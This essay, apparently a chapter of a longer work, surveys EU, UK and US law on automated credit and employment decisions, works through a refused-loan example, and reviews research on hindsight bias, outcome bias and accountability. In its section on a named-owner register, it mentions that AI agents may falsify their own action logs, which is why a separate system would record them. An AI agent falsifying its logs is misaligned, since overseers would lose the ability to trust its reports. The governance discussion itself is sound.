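Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. An organisation may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. When relying on a contract or consent, the organisation must let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Article 15 also gives the person a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

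A company that calculates a score can argue that the word "solely" exempts it, because somebody else makes the decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, considered this defence in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that supplies credit scores. After SCHUFA gave a lender negative information about a woman, called OQ in the judgment (CJEU, 2023), the lender refused her a loan. SCHUFA told OQ her score and described its methods in broad terms, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It said that its customers made the actual decisions.

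Jeffrey had defended much the same division of labour for scientists, who could report a probability and leave others to act on it. The CJEU did not accept this division as a way around Article 22. According to the German court that referred the case, banks refuse a loan in almost all cases when the score is too low. The CJEU held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. The agency must then meet one of Article 22's exceptions, whether or not the applicant objects.

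One of the court's reasons was that OQ couldn't have used her right to an explanation if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. The agency would have had no duty to explain the score, and the bank usually couldn't explain it because it doesn't know how the agency calculated it.

The ruling depends on how lenders behave. Verfassungsblog (2023), a blog on constitutional law, notes that the court relied on the German court's description of that behaviour. The judgment gives no percentage, so it is unclear whether the ruling would still apply if lenders followed a low score in only 70% of cases. A lender might also tell its staff to overrule the score occasionally to make it look less decisive. European data protection authorities have tried to prevent this with guidelines that require the person involved to have the authority and competence to change the decision.

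### What an explanation must contain

In the CJEU case *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone operator refused a woman, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, a credit assessment company, had found her insufficiently creditworthy. When CK asked for an explanation, Dun & Bradstreet said it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". It also gave her a score that showed very good credit, which did not match the refusal.

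An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that the company had broken the GDPR, but CK received no more information, and the city of Vienna declined to enforce the ruling. A second Austrian court appointed an expert to work out what information the company had to give her. The expert thought she needed the personal data it had used, the mathematical formula, her value for each factor and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The company would also have to list other scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

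The CJEU instead held that the company must explain the procedure and principles "actually applied" to CK's data, in a form she can understand. A formula or a full list of steps is not enough, because neither is concise or intelligible. The system's complexity does not excuse the company from explaining it. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result. If the score behind the refusal differed from the one she received, the company must explain the difference too.

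The words "actually applied" in effect create a legal requirement for an aligned explanation. CK cannot easily tell whether she has received one, because a simple explanation leaves out much of what she would need to check it. The court therefore let a forum examine the information on her behalf. If the company believes that the information contains trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much CK may see. A country cannot adopt a general rule that excludes trade secrets from disclosure.

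An accurate explanation can still leave an applicant with nothing to correct. If the company told CK that she would have passed had she been twenty years older, she could not change her age, but she would know about its effect and could argue that it should not have counted. The procedure is also slow. The CJEU ruled more than five years after the first Austrian court had found in her favour, in a dispute over a contract worth €10 a month.

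In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 of the GDPR as a list of circumstances in which organisations may use automated decisions. Under the proposal, a company could rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision instead. The proposal needs the agreement of the European Parliament and the member states' governments. The July 2026 amendment to the EU's AI Act was separate and did not change the GDPR.

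### The AI Act and the new right for borrowers

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, regulates both the design and the use of AI systems. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations that use these systems, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

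Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation from the deployer when a decision based on a high-risk system's output significantly affects them in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right also applies when an official weighed the output and made the final choice, so it covers decisions that fall outside Article 22.

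The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed many of the duties for high-risk systems, including those in Articles 14 and 26, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The postponed duties for stand-alone uses, which include credit assessment according to the National Law Review, now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026. Those for AI in regulated products such as medical devices now apply from 2 August 2028.

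The postponement does not seem to cover Article 86. Holistic AI's *Article 113*, an unofficial copy of the amended timetable, lists three sections of Chapter III as postponed to those dates, and Article 86 is in another chapter. On a plain reading, it has therefore applied since 2 August 2026. A lender could argue that the right does not yet cover any system, because the rule that classifies systems as high-risk is in one of the postponed sections.

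Even if the lender is wrong, Article 86 will be hard to use for now. Until December 2027, the AI Act does not oblige a bank to tell applicants that it used a high-risk system or to keep the system's logs. An applicant may not know to ask for an explanation, and the bank may not have kept the records needed to give a good one.

The EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive, which applies from 20 November 2026, gives people who apply for consumer credit a clearer right to human intervention. They can request it from the lender if a creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing of personal data. It includes a clear explanation, a chance to respond, and a review of both the assessment and the decision. A lender cannot avoid this duty by having an employee approve each result, because the directive covers assessments that "involve" automated processing. The directive contains little guidance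 on how the reviewer should weigh the evidence, and it does not give anyone a right to a loan.

### Britain and the United States

Britain kept Article 22 when it left the EU, then replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Since February 2026, organisations there have been able to make most significant automated decisions without relying on one of the three exceptions, but they must give people information about the decision, let them respond, and let them obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records.

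The British rules apply when a decision has no "meaningful human involvement", and ministers can make regulations about what that phrase covers. British courts may consider the *SCHUFA* judgment but do not have to follow it, so a credit agency in Britain has more room to argue that its score is only advice. For an ordinary loan, the applicant's safeguards are otherwise much the same as under the GDPR. The bigger change is that the lender no longer needs a special justification for automating the decision.

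American lenders must give reasons for refusing credit, though they do not have to offer human review. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974, a lender generally has 30 days from receiving a complete application to tell the applicant its decision. If it refuses, it must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. It cannot just say that the applicant failed to reach the required score or did not meet its internal standards.

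The official commentary to Regulation B requires a lender to disclose the factors it actually considered or scored, even if the applicant would not see why a factor, such as the age of a car, matters. According to the commentary, giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant. In a points system, the lender can find the main reasons by comparing the applicant with people who only just passed. Suppose those people average 35 points for length of credit history and 30 for existing debt, while the applicant has 10 and 25. The applicant is 25 points short on credit history and 5 short on debt, so credit history is the more important reason. A machine-learning model may not assign separate points to each factor. The lender then needs another way to rank them, because Regulation B makes no exception for such models.

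When a loan officer decides instead, the commentary requires the reasons to relate to the factors that the officer actually reviewed. Regulation B therefore requires reasons that match the actual basis for the decision, whether a person or a machine made it. This is easier to enforce when software decides, because an examiner can run the same version again with different data, which is impossible with a loan officer.

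When an applicant could supply missing information, Regulation B also lets the lender send a notice specifying what it needs and by when, instead of refusing the application. If the applicant asks, a lender that considers credit history must also consider information suggesting that the history is misleading.

American law also treats credit agencies differently than the CJEU does. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a lender that refuses someone partly because of a credit report must tell the applicant that the agency did not make the decision and cannot give the specific reasons for it. The lender has to find those reasons itself, even if it bought the score from another company.

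California went further in employment in September 2026, when it banned dismissals decided by AI alone. The value of such a ban depends on what the manager who approves a dismissal has to do. California's separate privacy regulations, which businesses using automated decision systems must follow from January 2027, include a useful definition of human involvement. A person counts as involved only if they know how to interpret the output, review it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision.

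### One refused loan

Suppose that in December 2026 Marta applies online to a bank in the EU for €9,000 to buy a car. The bank earns €900 if she repays and loses €8,100 on average if she doesn't. If *p* is the probability of default, lending breaks even when 900(1 − *p*) = 8,100*p*, which gives *p* = 0.10. The bank therefore refuses anyone whose probability of default is above 10%. A credit agency puts Marta's at 12%, so the bank would expect to lose €180 by lending to her. But the agency does not know that she repaid two loans in another country before she moved 14 months ago.

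The software rejects Marta's application within seconds. The bank must tell her without delay that she was refused, that the assessment was automated, and that she can ask for a human assessment and contest the decision. The evidence is now in three places. The bank has her application, the score and the 10% cut-off, while the agency has the data and weights behind the score. Marta has the records of her earlier loans, but she doesn't know that they matter.

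Marta asks both companies for an explanation. The bank can explain its cut-off, but only the agency can explain the 12%. Because the bank refuses almost everyone above 10%, the agency's score also counts as a decision under the *SCHUFA* judgment, so Marta can use Article 15 against the agency. The agency, which normally has a month to reply, tells her that her estimate would have been 7% with five years of credit history instead of 14 months.

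Marta sends her foreign loan statements to the bank and asks for a human review. The loan officer can read them, although the agency's software could not accept them. If the officer treats them as equivalent to five years of local history, the estimate falls to 7%, and the bank can expect to gain €270. But the bank has no statistics on applicants with foreign records, so the officer has to judge whether the statements are equivalent to local history. An officer who only checks that the software applied the cut-off correctly will refuse her again. The bank holds any notes the officer made.

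If the bank still refuses, Marta can use its complaints procedure or an independent dispute body, complain to the data protection authority, or go to court. The authority can demand evidence from both companies, including the weights that the agency keeps secret. It can order a proper explanation or the correction of false data, but it cannot order the bank to lend to her just because another bank would have.

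In the United States, the bank would probably have told Marta from the start that her credit history was too short. She would have needed to deal with only one company, and the bank would have had to consider her foreign statements if she asked. But she would have had no right to insist that a person read them.

### A name on each decision

These laws hold organisations accountable, but an organisation may have to explain a decision that nobody in it remembers making. *Who Can Say No?*, by Rikard Rosenbacke and colleagues, proposes making a named person responsible for every consequential decision about advanced AI, and for decisions that hospitals, banks and ministries make with its help. The decision record described earlier must include a challenge from someone whose pay and promotion do not depend on the decision, and must show whether the decision-maker accepted, overrode or ignored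 that challenge.

A bank that handles 100,000 applications a year cannot have a manager consider each one. For AI agents, which keep acting on an instruction after the person who gave it has moved on, the paper proposes a register. Each agent would have a named owner, a one-line purpose, only the permissions it needs and an expiry date. A separate system would record each agent's actions, because an agent may falsify its own log. If Marta's bank used the register, its head of lending might be the named owner of the software that applies the 10% rule, and the software would stop at the end of June unless someone renewed it. Someone would then have to check regularly that the rule still suited the bank's customers, but nobody would have decided Marta's own case before the refusal.

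A serious bad outcome, or a credible sign that the process had failed, would lead to a public review. The reviewers would judge the decision, not its outcome. They would ask whether the decision-maker had disclosed the evidence, stated the uncertainty and answered any warning in writing, and whether the critic had been punished. A good record would help someone defend a reasonable decision that turned out badly.

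This comes close to the peer standard, but it tests procedure more than judgment. A manager could answer a warning in writing but give a poor reason, and it would still take someone who understood lending to recognise that. *Who Can Say No?* leaves each sector to define what evidence is enough, so the professions would have to supply much of the standard.

*Who Can Say No?* also describes how such records fail. Naming someone in a record has no effect if the record cannot lead to a correction or a sanction. Staff may log a challenge only after the decision, to make it look as though dissent could have changed it. Too much personal exposure also encourages people to choose whatever is easiest to defend, like a surgeon who keeps his death rate down by refusing very sick patients. The head of lending might lower the cut-off from 10% to 5% because she is held responsible for every default, while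 nobody counts the good customers she turns away. The paper acknowledges that judging the process only reduces this problem, and that some failures will not trace back to one person.

There is little direct evidence that the scheme would work. The paper supports the scheme with theories of governance and a list of fifty older mechanisms, including flight recorders and product recalls. Three of its four authors work on tools for this kind of decision review, and they disclose this.

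*Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* (Hill, 2026) describes a failure that could happen even if everyone kept honest records. An analyst writes a careful assessment, an AI system summarises it accurately, a manager turns the summary into a briefing, and an executive approves the recommendation. Each step looks competent, but important assumptions and doubts are lost between them. At Marta's bank, an analyst might have warned that the default estimates were unreliable for people who had recently moved to the country. If the warning never reached the head of lending, she would approve a rule without knowing its main weakness. The paper is theoretical and does not measure how often this happens, but the risk it describes is a good reason to keep the original doubts attached to a recommendation until someone approves it.

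### Protecting applicants and testing competence

The existing laws mostly protect the person affected by a decision, whereas the peer standard tests the competence of whoever made it. Suppose Marta's bank miscalculates its break-even point and refuses everyone above 4%. It can still send accurate notices, explain its scores and offer reviews that apply the same mistaken cut-off. The rights Marta used do not require the bank to show that a competent lender could have chosen 4%. A bank still breaks the law if it hides its reasons from her, even if every expert would defend its cut-off.

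Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act address the competence only of the people who oversee the system. Banking supervisors also examine lending models, mainly to keep banks financially sound, and an applicant who is refused a loan has no part in that process.

The two approaches also treat uncertainty differently. Colleagues may ask a doctor to justify a whole range of probabilities, as in the treatment example. Marta's bank and the agency must explain how they reached 12% and what followed from it, but no rule expressly requires them to tell her how uncertain that figure is.

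The table compares the rules and the named-owner proposal with the peer standard that courts apply to doctors under *Bolam*. The business judgment rule, which applies to company directors, is more lenient.

| | EU and UK rules | Regulation B | Named-owner proposal | Peer standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who answers** | The organisation that uses the data or makes the decision | The lender | A named person, within an organisation that also answers | The professional, and often the employer |
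| **To whom** | The person affected, then a regulator or court | The applicant, then a regulator or court | An independent supervisor, with a summary for the public | A court or professional body that hears expert colleagues |
| **What counts as a reason** | An understandable account of how the system used the person's data | The specific factors that mattered most | The evidence, the stated doubts and written answers to warnings | An account of the evidence and risks that competent colleagues could accept |
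| **What test is applied** | Whether the law allowed the automated decision and the person received the required safeguards | Whether the stated reasons are specific and accurate | Whether the decision-maker followed a sound process, whatever the outcome | Whether a responsible body of colleagues could have made the same choice on what was known |
| **What follows** | An explanation, a review, corrected data, compensation or a fine | A corrected notice, damages or regulatory action | A correction, a change in the organisation or a sanction | Damages or professional discipline if the decision fails the test |

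## Experiments on judging and blaming decision-makers after the outcome is known

The peer standard works only if reviewers can set aside what happened later. McNair asked the *Bolam* jury to do this when he warned against "1957 spectacles", and doctors at a morbidity and mortality conference must do it when they know the patient has died. Since the 1970s psychologists have tested whether people can do this. They usually give several groups the same decision with different outcomes, so any difference beyond chance between the groups' judgments comes from the outcome.

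Knowing the outcome of a decision can distort how people judge it in two ways. Hindsight bias is the tendency to think, after an event, that it was more likely or easier to foresee than it was. Outcome bias is the tendency to judge a decision by how it turned out rather than by what was known at the time. A reviewer who accepts that a patient had only an 8% chance of dying has avoided hindsight bias, but may still think worse of the decision to operate because the patient died.

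### Hindsight about an unfamiliar war

In *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003; first published in 1975), about 370 students in Israel read short descriptions of real events, such as the war that began in 1814 between British forces and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Some students read only the description. Others also read a final sentence that presented one of four possible endings as true, although three of the four were false. All the students then estimated how likely each ending had been, given the description.

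In one group of students, those who had read no ending put the chance of a British victory at 34% on average, and those who had read that the British won put it at 57%. The estimated chance of a Gurkha victory rose from 21% to 38% among those who had read that the Gurkhas won. Reading that an outcome had happened raised its estimated probability in all 24 comparisons across the events, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. It also changed which facts students considered relevant. Those who believed that the British had won thought it much more relevant that British officers had learned caution after sharp defeats.

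Raising the estimate can be justified, because an outcome is evidence about how the world works. Fischhoff accepted that someone who had seen several similar wars could reasonably learn from one more. His other two experiments are better evidence of bias. In one, he asked 80 students to answer as they would have done without knowing the ending, and the average effect was still 9.2 points. In the other, 94 students estimated the answers given by students who did not know the ending. This task has a correct answer, and those who had read an ending missed it by an average of 8.7 points in the direction of that ending. Of the three tasks, it is also the closest to peer review, where colleagues must judge what somebody else could have seen.

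Attempts to replicate the work have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online record of replications, lists a success from 2021 with 890 participants and two failures from 2024 and 2025, both of which also examined symptoms of depression. The failures are a reason for caution about the size of the effect in any particular group, but they do not outweigh the later experiments, several of which found the same bias in doctors judging medical cases.

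### Outcome bias when the odds are known

To separate the two biases, Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, told people the probabilities. In their best-known case, a 55-year-old man with chest pain could have a bypass operation that would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients died from it. His doctor decided to go ahead. In one version the operation succeeded, and in the other the man died.

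Twenty students rated this and other medical decisions from 3 (clearly correct) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). The doctor's choice scored 0.85 on average when the man lived and −0.05 when he died. Across all matched pairs, successful decisions scored 0.70 points higher. Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether the outcome should count, and seven said no. Those seven were biased too, including some who were sure they had ignored the outcome.

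Medicine is never as simple as the description, so the students could have thought that the death might reveal something the doctor should have noticed. Baron and Hershey therefore ran another experiment about bets settled by a fair roulette wheel, where the result contains no information about how well the person had thought beforehand. A man could take $200 for certain or an 80% chance of $300. Forty students rated his decision to gamble on a scale from −30 to 30, giving it an average of 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. If he took the $200, they rated him more highly when they learned that the gamble would have failed.

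The original medical experiment was tiny, but its result held up when Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the bypass case with 692 people recruited online. Each person read only one version, as a real reviewer would. Ratings of the decision differed between the success and failure versions by at least 0.77 standard deviations, a large effect for this kind of experiment. The difference was still 0.64 among people who said that the outcome should not count, so agreeing with the peer standard does not mean that a person can apply it.

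### Doctors reviewing the same care

Students may be poor substitutes for experienced colleagues. In *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991) asked 112 practising anaesthetists to judge 21 cases in which patients had been harmed. The researchers wrote a second version of each case, identical except that a temporary injury became permanent or a permanent one temporary. The anaesthetists did not know the purpose of the study.

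Changing a temporary injury to a permanent one reduced the share of "appropriate" ratings by 31 percentage points, and the reverse change raised it by 28 points. The pattern appeared clearly in 15 of the 21 pairs. The raters were the people who would sit on a real panel or testify for a colleague, and they used their own sense of reasonable practice, much as expert witnesses do under *Bolam*.

In a Dutch study, *Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome*, and other biases, Plaum, Visser and colleagues (2024) sent short written cases to 191 emergency doctors and general practitioners. They chose cases in which the quality of care ranged from excellent to poor. One group was not told how the cases ended, which helps to show whether bad outcomes make reviewers too harsh or good outcomes make them too lenient. The table gives the share of doctors who considered the care adequate in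 three of the cases.

| Case and intended quality of care | Bad outcome | No outcome given | Good outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abdominal pain, good care | 44% | 84% | 88% |
| Injury, below-average care | 9% | 31% | 43% |
| Chest pain, poor care | 5% | 8% | 24% |

The bad outcome lowered reviewers' opinions most for the doctor who had given good care. Fewer than half of reviewers approved of that care when the outcome was bad, compared with five in six without the bad outcome. In the chest pain case, reviewers already disliked the care, so a bad outcome could hardly lower their opinion, but a good outcome seems to have led some reviewers to excuse the doctor. The groups were small, so the exact size of the good outcome's effect is uncertain. In a fourth case, about a headache, the care was excellent and the outcome made no significant difference.

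Because of this pattern, a forum that meets only after something has gone wrong will judge some competent but unlucky people too harshly. It will also never review incompetent people whose decisions happened to turn out well. Plaum and colleagues suggest reviewing cases whatever their outcome, which would at least include this second group.

Teachers show the same tendency when they mark trainees. In *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation*, van Sassen, Mamede and colleagues (2025) asked 62 supervisors of trainee general practitioners to give each of six diagnoses a mark out of ten. In every case the trainee had overlooked a second possible diagnosis. For example, a trainee treated a breathless patient for pneumonia without considering a blood clot in the lung. The oversight did no harm if the patient recovered on antibiotics, but it did if the patient had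 a clot.

The average mark was 6.26 when the patient's outcome was good and 5.25 when it was bad. The pass mark in the Netherlands is 6, so a bad outcome turned the average mark from a pass into a fail. About 97% of the supervisors' comments concerned the trainee's reasoning, and hardly any mentioned the outcome. The supervisors were probably sincere, since the trainee's reasoning contained a real oversight in both versions. But a trainee who read only the comments could not have known that the patient's outcome had affected the mark.

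### When an outcome is fair evidence

The reviewers may not have been entirely wrong. A one-page summary leaves out a great deal, and a permanent injury could suggest that the anaesthetist missed something the summary omitted. Baron and Hershey accept that a bad outcome is a reasonable clue when a reviewer does not know what the decision-maker knew. *Hindsight Evidence*, an article in the Columbia Law Review, argues that judges often have to decide whether an outcome is evidence of the quality of a decision, but do so inconsistently.

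Outcomes are also better evidence when there are many of them. If one patient dies after an operation with an 8% death rate, a reviewer learns almost nothing about the surgeon. If 30 of a surgeon's 100 similar patients die, then the surgeon is performing badly, the patients are at higher risk than assumed, or the 8% figure is wrong. Likewise, if a bank's software gives an applicant a 7% chance of default, one default is unremarkable, but a 20% default rate among a thousand such applicants shows that the estimates are too low. A forum can therefore judge a frequently used decision rule largely by its results, whether a person or a machine applies it. It has no such record for the rare, one-off choices that defenders of human authority care about most.

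### A flood before and after

Negligence trials combine both difficulties, because jurors judge a single event after hearing how it ended. Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, tested how this affects verdicts by playing 76 Stanford University students a half-hour recording, with slides, about a drawbridge in Duluth. The city could pay $100,000 a year for an operator who would raise the bridge in winter if ice or debris threatened to block the river. A flood would cause $1 million in damage.

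The legal test came from a formula by the American judge Learned Hand, under which a precaution is reasonable if it costs less than the harm multiplied by its probability. Here the threshold probability was 100,000/1,000,000, or 10%. The students only had to decide whether the yearly chance of a preventable flood was above 10%, without choosing a decision rule or weighing one harm against another.

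One group heard the evidence at a planning meeting before the city had decided, and 6 of 25 (24%) would have hired the operator. A second group heard nearly the same testimony at a trial, after the city had gone without an operator and the river had flooded a bakery. Of these students, 15 of 26 (58%) found the city liable, although about three quarters of the first group would have made the same choice as the city.

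The evidence was close enough to the threshold that a modest change in the estimate could reverse the verdict. A meteorologist testified that the river had reached dangerous levels in five of the past 60 years, or about 8%, but had never risen as high as the new bridge. Other witnesses disagreed about how often boats broke loose. The treatment example has the same weakness, because its range of 5–30% includes the threshold of 20%. If a doctor reasonably estimates 17.5% and decides not to treat, that decision will look like a mistake to a reviewer whose estimate is only a few points higher.

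The students' reasoning is less clear. Their probability estimates clustered on either side of 10%, so some may have decided whom to blame first and then picked a number to match. A trial also invites people to assign blame more than a planning meeting does. Kamin and Rachlinski acknowledge both possibilities and add that the planners might have been too optimistic, but the city would lose under any of these explanations.

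Because nearly everything except the ending stays the same, an experiment using a written or recorded case can identify what causes a difference in judgment, but it can't show how often real panels reach unfair verdicts. Real jurors deliberate together and hear instructions on the burden of proof, and the students in this experiment did neither. A hospital panel can also question the doctor and ask for missing records. Kamin and Rachlinski point out that most civil claims settle before trial, so individual lawyers' judgments about a case may matter more than those of juries. That makes the lack of group discussion less serious, but the lawyers would still know far more about the case than a student with a recording.

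### Remedies for reviewers

The simplest remedy is to tell reviewers to ignore the outcome, but this had little effect on Fischhoff's students. Kamin and Rachlinski tried a stronger instruction with a third group, 25 students acting as jurors. The judge warned them that hindsight is always 20/20 and asked them to think of all the ways events might have gone differently. Fourteen of them (56%) still found the city liable, almost the same share as without the warning.

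Earlier researchers had no more success when they urged people to try harder, paid them for unbiased answers or explained the bias to them. Reflection did not help the supervisors in van Sassen's study either. They marked the trainees again after writing feedback, and the marks stayed the same.

Some methods that change the task have done better. In the earlier experiments that Kamin and Rachlinski review, people became less biased, though not unbiased, when they had to state reasons why a different outcome might have occurred. The Duluth jurors only had to imagine alternatives, and may not have done so. A verdict form could require jurors to write these alternatives down. Conklin (2022), in *I Knew It All Along*, is more hopeful about instructions and describes one given to jurors before the trial as promising. Because the instruction in the Duluth experiment failed, a court would need more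 than one encouraging result before relying on this one.

The surest way to keep an outcome from biasing reviewers is to withhold it from them. A hospital could give a panel the patient's notes up to the moment of the decision and mix in cases that ended well, so that the panel could not assume a bad outcome. This is much harder in court. A trial could be split so that one jury judges the decision before another hears about the injury, but the first jury could still infer from the lawsuit that someone was harmed.

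A note written before the outcome, like the one suggested for the doctor, can also limit the damage. Reviewers may dispute the doctor's range, but they cannot mistake their own later estimate for it. Software has an advantage here because it can store its estimate automatically. The 12% that the credit agency gave Marta will still be on record after she repays or defaults. Reviewers can still decide that the estimate should have been different.

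### Whether expecting to be judged improves a decision

An imperfect forum might still be worth having if expecting to face it makes people think more carefully. *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999), a review of the experiments by Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock, found that this expectation helps only under particular conditions. People think most self-critically when they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will answer to an audience whose views they do not know. The audience should also be well informed, interested in accuracy, more concerned with how people reason than with a particular result, and entitled to question them.

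When people know what their audience thinks, they tend to shift towards its opinion instead of thinking the question through. When they learn that they must explain a choice they have already made, they tend to look for arguments in its favour. A morbidity and mortality conference meets several of the conditions for accountability to improve judgment, since the colleagues are experts and the doctors know about the conference in advance. But a trainee usually knows what the senior doctors believe, so the conference may teach the trainee to agree with them.

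Extra care can also make a judgment worse. In an experiment by Tetlock and Richard Boettger, people predicted a student's grades from a useful fact, such as how many hours the student studied, mixed with irrelevant details. The details weakened the influence of the useful fact, especially when people expected to justify their predictions. People who expected to do so were apparently trying to take everything into account, including details they should have ignored.

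In experiments published in 1996, Karen Siegel-Jacobs and Frank Yates compared process accountability, in which people answer for how they reached a judgment, with outcome accountability, in which they answer for whether it proved correct. People who expected questions about their procedure made better-calibrated judgments, meaning that their stated probabilities were closer to how often things turned out to be true. Outcome accountability brought no similar benefit. This supports the peer standard's focus on reasoning.

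*Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (2017), by Welton Chang, Philip Tetlock and colleagues, complicates that conclusion with a much longer experiment. It randomly assigned more than a thousand forecasters in a ten-month tournament to different kinds of accountability. Forecasters who had to answer for either their results or their methods were more accurate than those who answered for neither. Answering for results improved accuracy more, and the gap grew over time, but forecasters who answered for their methods were better at sharing knowledge that helped others.

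The forecasters received scores on many predictions, so luck had time to even out and they could learn from their mistakes. A laboratory session is too short for that. A surgeon deciding about one unusual patient also has no series of comparable results to learn from. Outcome accountability therefore seems best for frequent decisions with quick feedback, and process accountability for isolated ones. A loan officer who sees repayment figures each year can reasonably answer for both outcomes and process.

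### Defensive decisions

People who fear blame can protect themselves by making defensive decisions. They believe one option is best for the organisation but choose another because it is easier to justify if things go wrong. Doctors do this when they treat everybody to avoid an inquiry.

Florian Artinger, Sabrina Artinger and Gerd Gigerenzer surveyed 950 managers in a public administration for *C. Y. A.* (2019) to measure how common defensive decisions are. About 80% admitted that at least one of their most important recent decisions was defensive. On average, roughly a quarter of these decisions were. The figures depend on what managers were willing to admit, but they are probably not inflated, because few people have a reason to admit to a defensive decision they did not make. They also come from a single administration, so they are a poor guide to hospitals or banks.

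Having to explain their choices sometimes led these managers to act against the conclusion they had reached after weighing the doubts. The argument for human authority assumes instead that having to explain a choice makes a person weigh the doubts honestly. An organisation that wants managers' real judgment has to make it safe for them to make well-reasoned decisions that turn out badly, and outcome bias makes this difficult.

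Even when software makes the decisions, the people who set its thresholds may fear an inquiry. A head of lending, for example, might lower the cut-off to avoid blame for defaults. That defensive rule would then affect every applicant, although it is easier to discover than a defensive habit because the number is written down.

### Blame when a machine gives advice

Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray found in nine studies that many people objected to machines making moral decisions, even when the decisions turned out well. The studies, reported in *People are averse to machines making moral decisions* (2018), covered driving, law, medicine and war. The aversion was connected with a belief that machines cannot fully think or feel, and people were more willing to accept a machine that only advised a person. This is evidence that people hold a view close to Weizenbaum's, but not that the view is right.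 The studies predate the spread of chatbots, which may have changed what people think a machine can understand.

A machine's advice changes how others judge the person who makes the decision. Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer tested this in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021) with a representative sample of 2,000 American adults. Each read about a doctor who received a treatment recommendation from an AI system, accepted or rejected it, and harmed the patient. When the system recommended standard care, doctors who accepted the advice were blamed less than those who rejected it. When it recommended unusual care, rejecting the advice and giving standard care did not similarly reduce blame.

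Lawyers had worried that doctors would ignore useful but unconventional advice for fear of being sued. The result suggests that this fear is exaggerated, at least as far as jurors are concerned. It also means that a doctor cannot count on "I used my own judgment" as a defence.

In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, Michael Bernstein and colleagues (2025) asked more than 1,300 people to act as jurors in a case against a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or lung cancer. For the brain bleed, 50% sided with the patient if an AI system had missed it too, and about 73% did if the system had found it and the radiologist had disagreed. For the cancer, the figures were about 64% and 79%. Jurors tended to be more lenient when they learned how often the system raised false alarms.

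A juror can fairly consider the system's warning because, unlike the outcome, it was available to the radiologist beforehand. Its weight should depend on how often such warnings are right. If half of them are false, a careful radiologist will have to reject many, and the one that reaches court will be one where the system was right. Jurors who hear about that warning alone are judging the radiologist's override by its outcome. A radiologist who expects this has another reason to defer to the system, even when the scan looks clear.

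These mock jurors read short summaries and heard no opposing experts on what a competent radiologist would have done. The studies are better evidence of what influences opinion than of how much a real verdict would change. They also don't show what doctors do when they expect such verdicts, although the findings on defensive managers give some reason for concern.

Surveys of the general public have covered the simpler question of who should decide. In a Pew Research Center survey of about 11,000 American adults in December 2022, 71% opposed letting AI make a final hiring decision and 7% were in favour. In a survey of about 3,500 people in Britain, published by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute in 2025, around two thirds said that procedures for appealing against AI decisions would make them more comfortable with the technology. The two findings are compatible but support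 different arrangements. The American result favours having a person make the final decision, while the British result would allow software to decide first if someone with the power to change the decision hears appeals.

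## Accuracy of people, machines and human reviewers on uncertain cases

Many people who want a human to make the final decision may assume that a human decides better, at least when a case is unusual or there is little evidence. Psychologists were testing this assumption before most organisations had computers. They have mostly compared predictions, which are only one part of a decision, because later events can show whether a prediction was right.

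### Meehl and the broken leg

In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, which compared two ways of combining information about a person. In the clinical method, a clinician reads the file, perhaps talks to the patient, and forms an opinion. A statistical or "mechanical" method puts facts into a formula that always gives the same answer for the same facts. Meehl found about 20 studies that compared the two, and the formula nearly always did at least as well. In one early study, a formula predicted the results of shock therapy better than a meeting of psychiatric staff did, although some of its inputs were vague impressions of the kind psychiatrists form. People may therefore be useful for gathering information even when a formula is better at combining it.

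Meehl also gave the best-known argument for overruling a formula. Suppose a formula gives a 90% chance that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight. His doctor then reports that he has just broken his leg. The 90% estimate is now clearly wrong, but the formula doesn't include broken legs because they are too rare to matter in most cases.

Meehl did not think this gave clinicians much freedom. A broken leg is easy to verify and almost certain to keep someone at home. Clinicians rarely have such a clear fact about a patient, and more often have a feeling that the patient is an exception.

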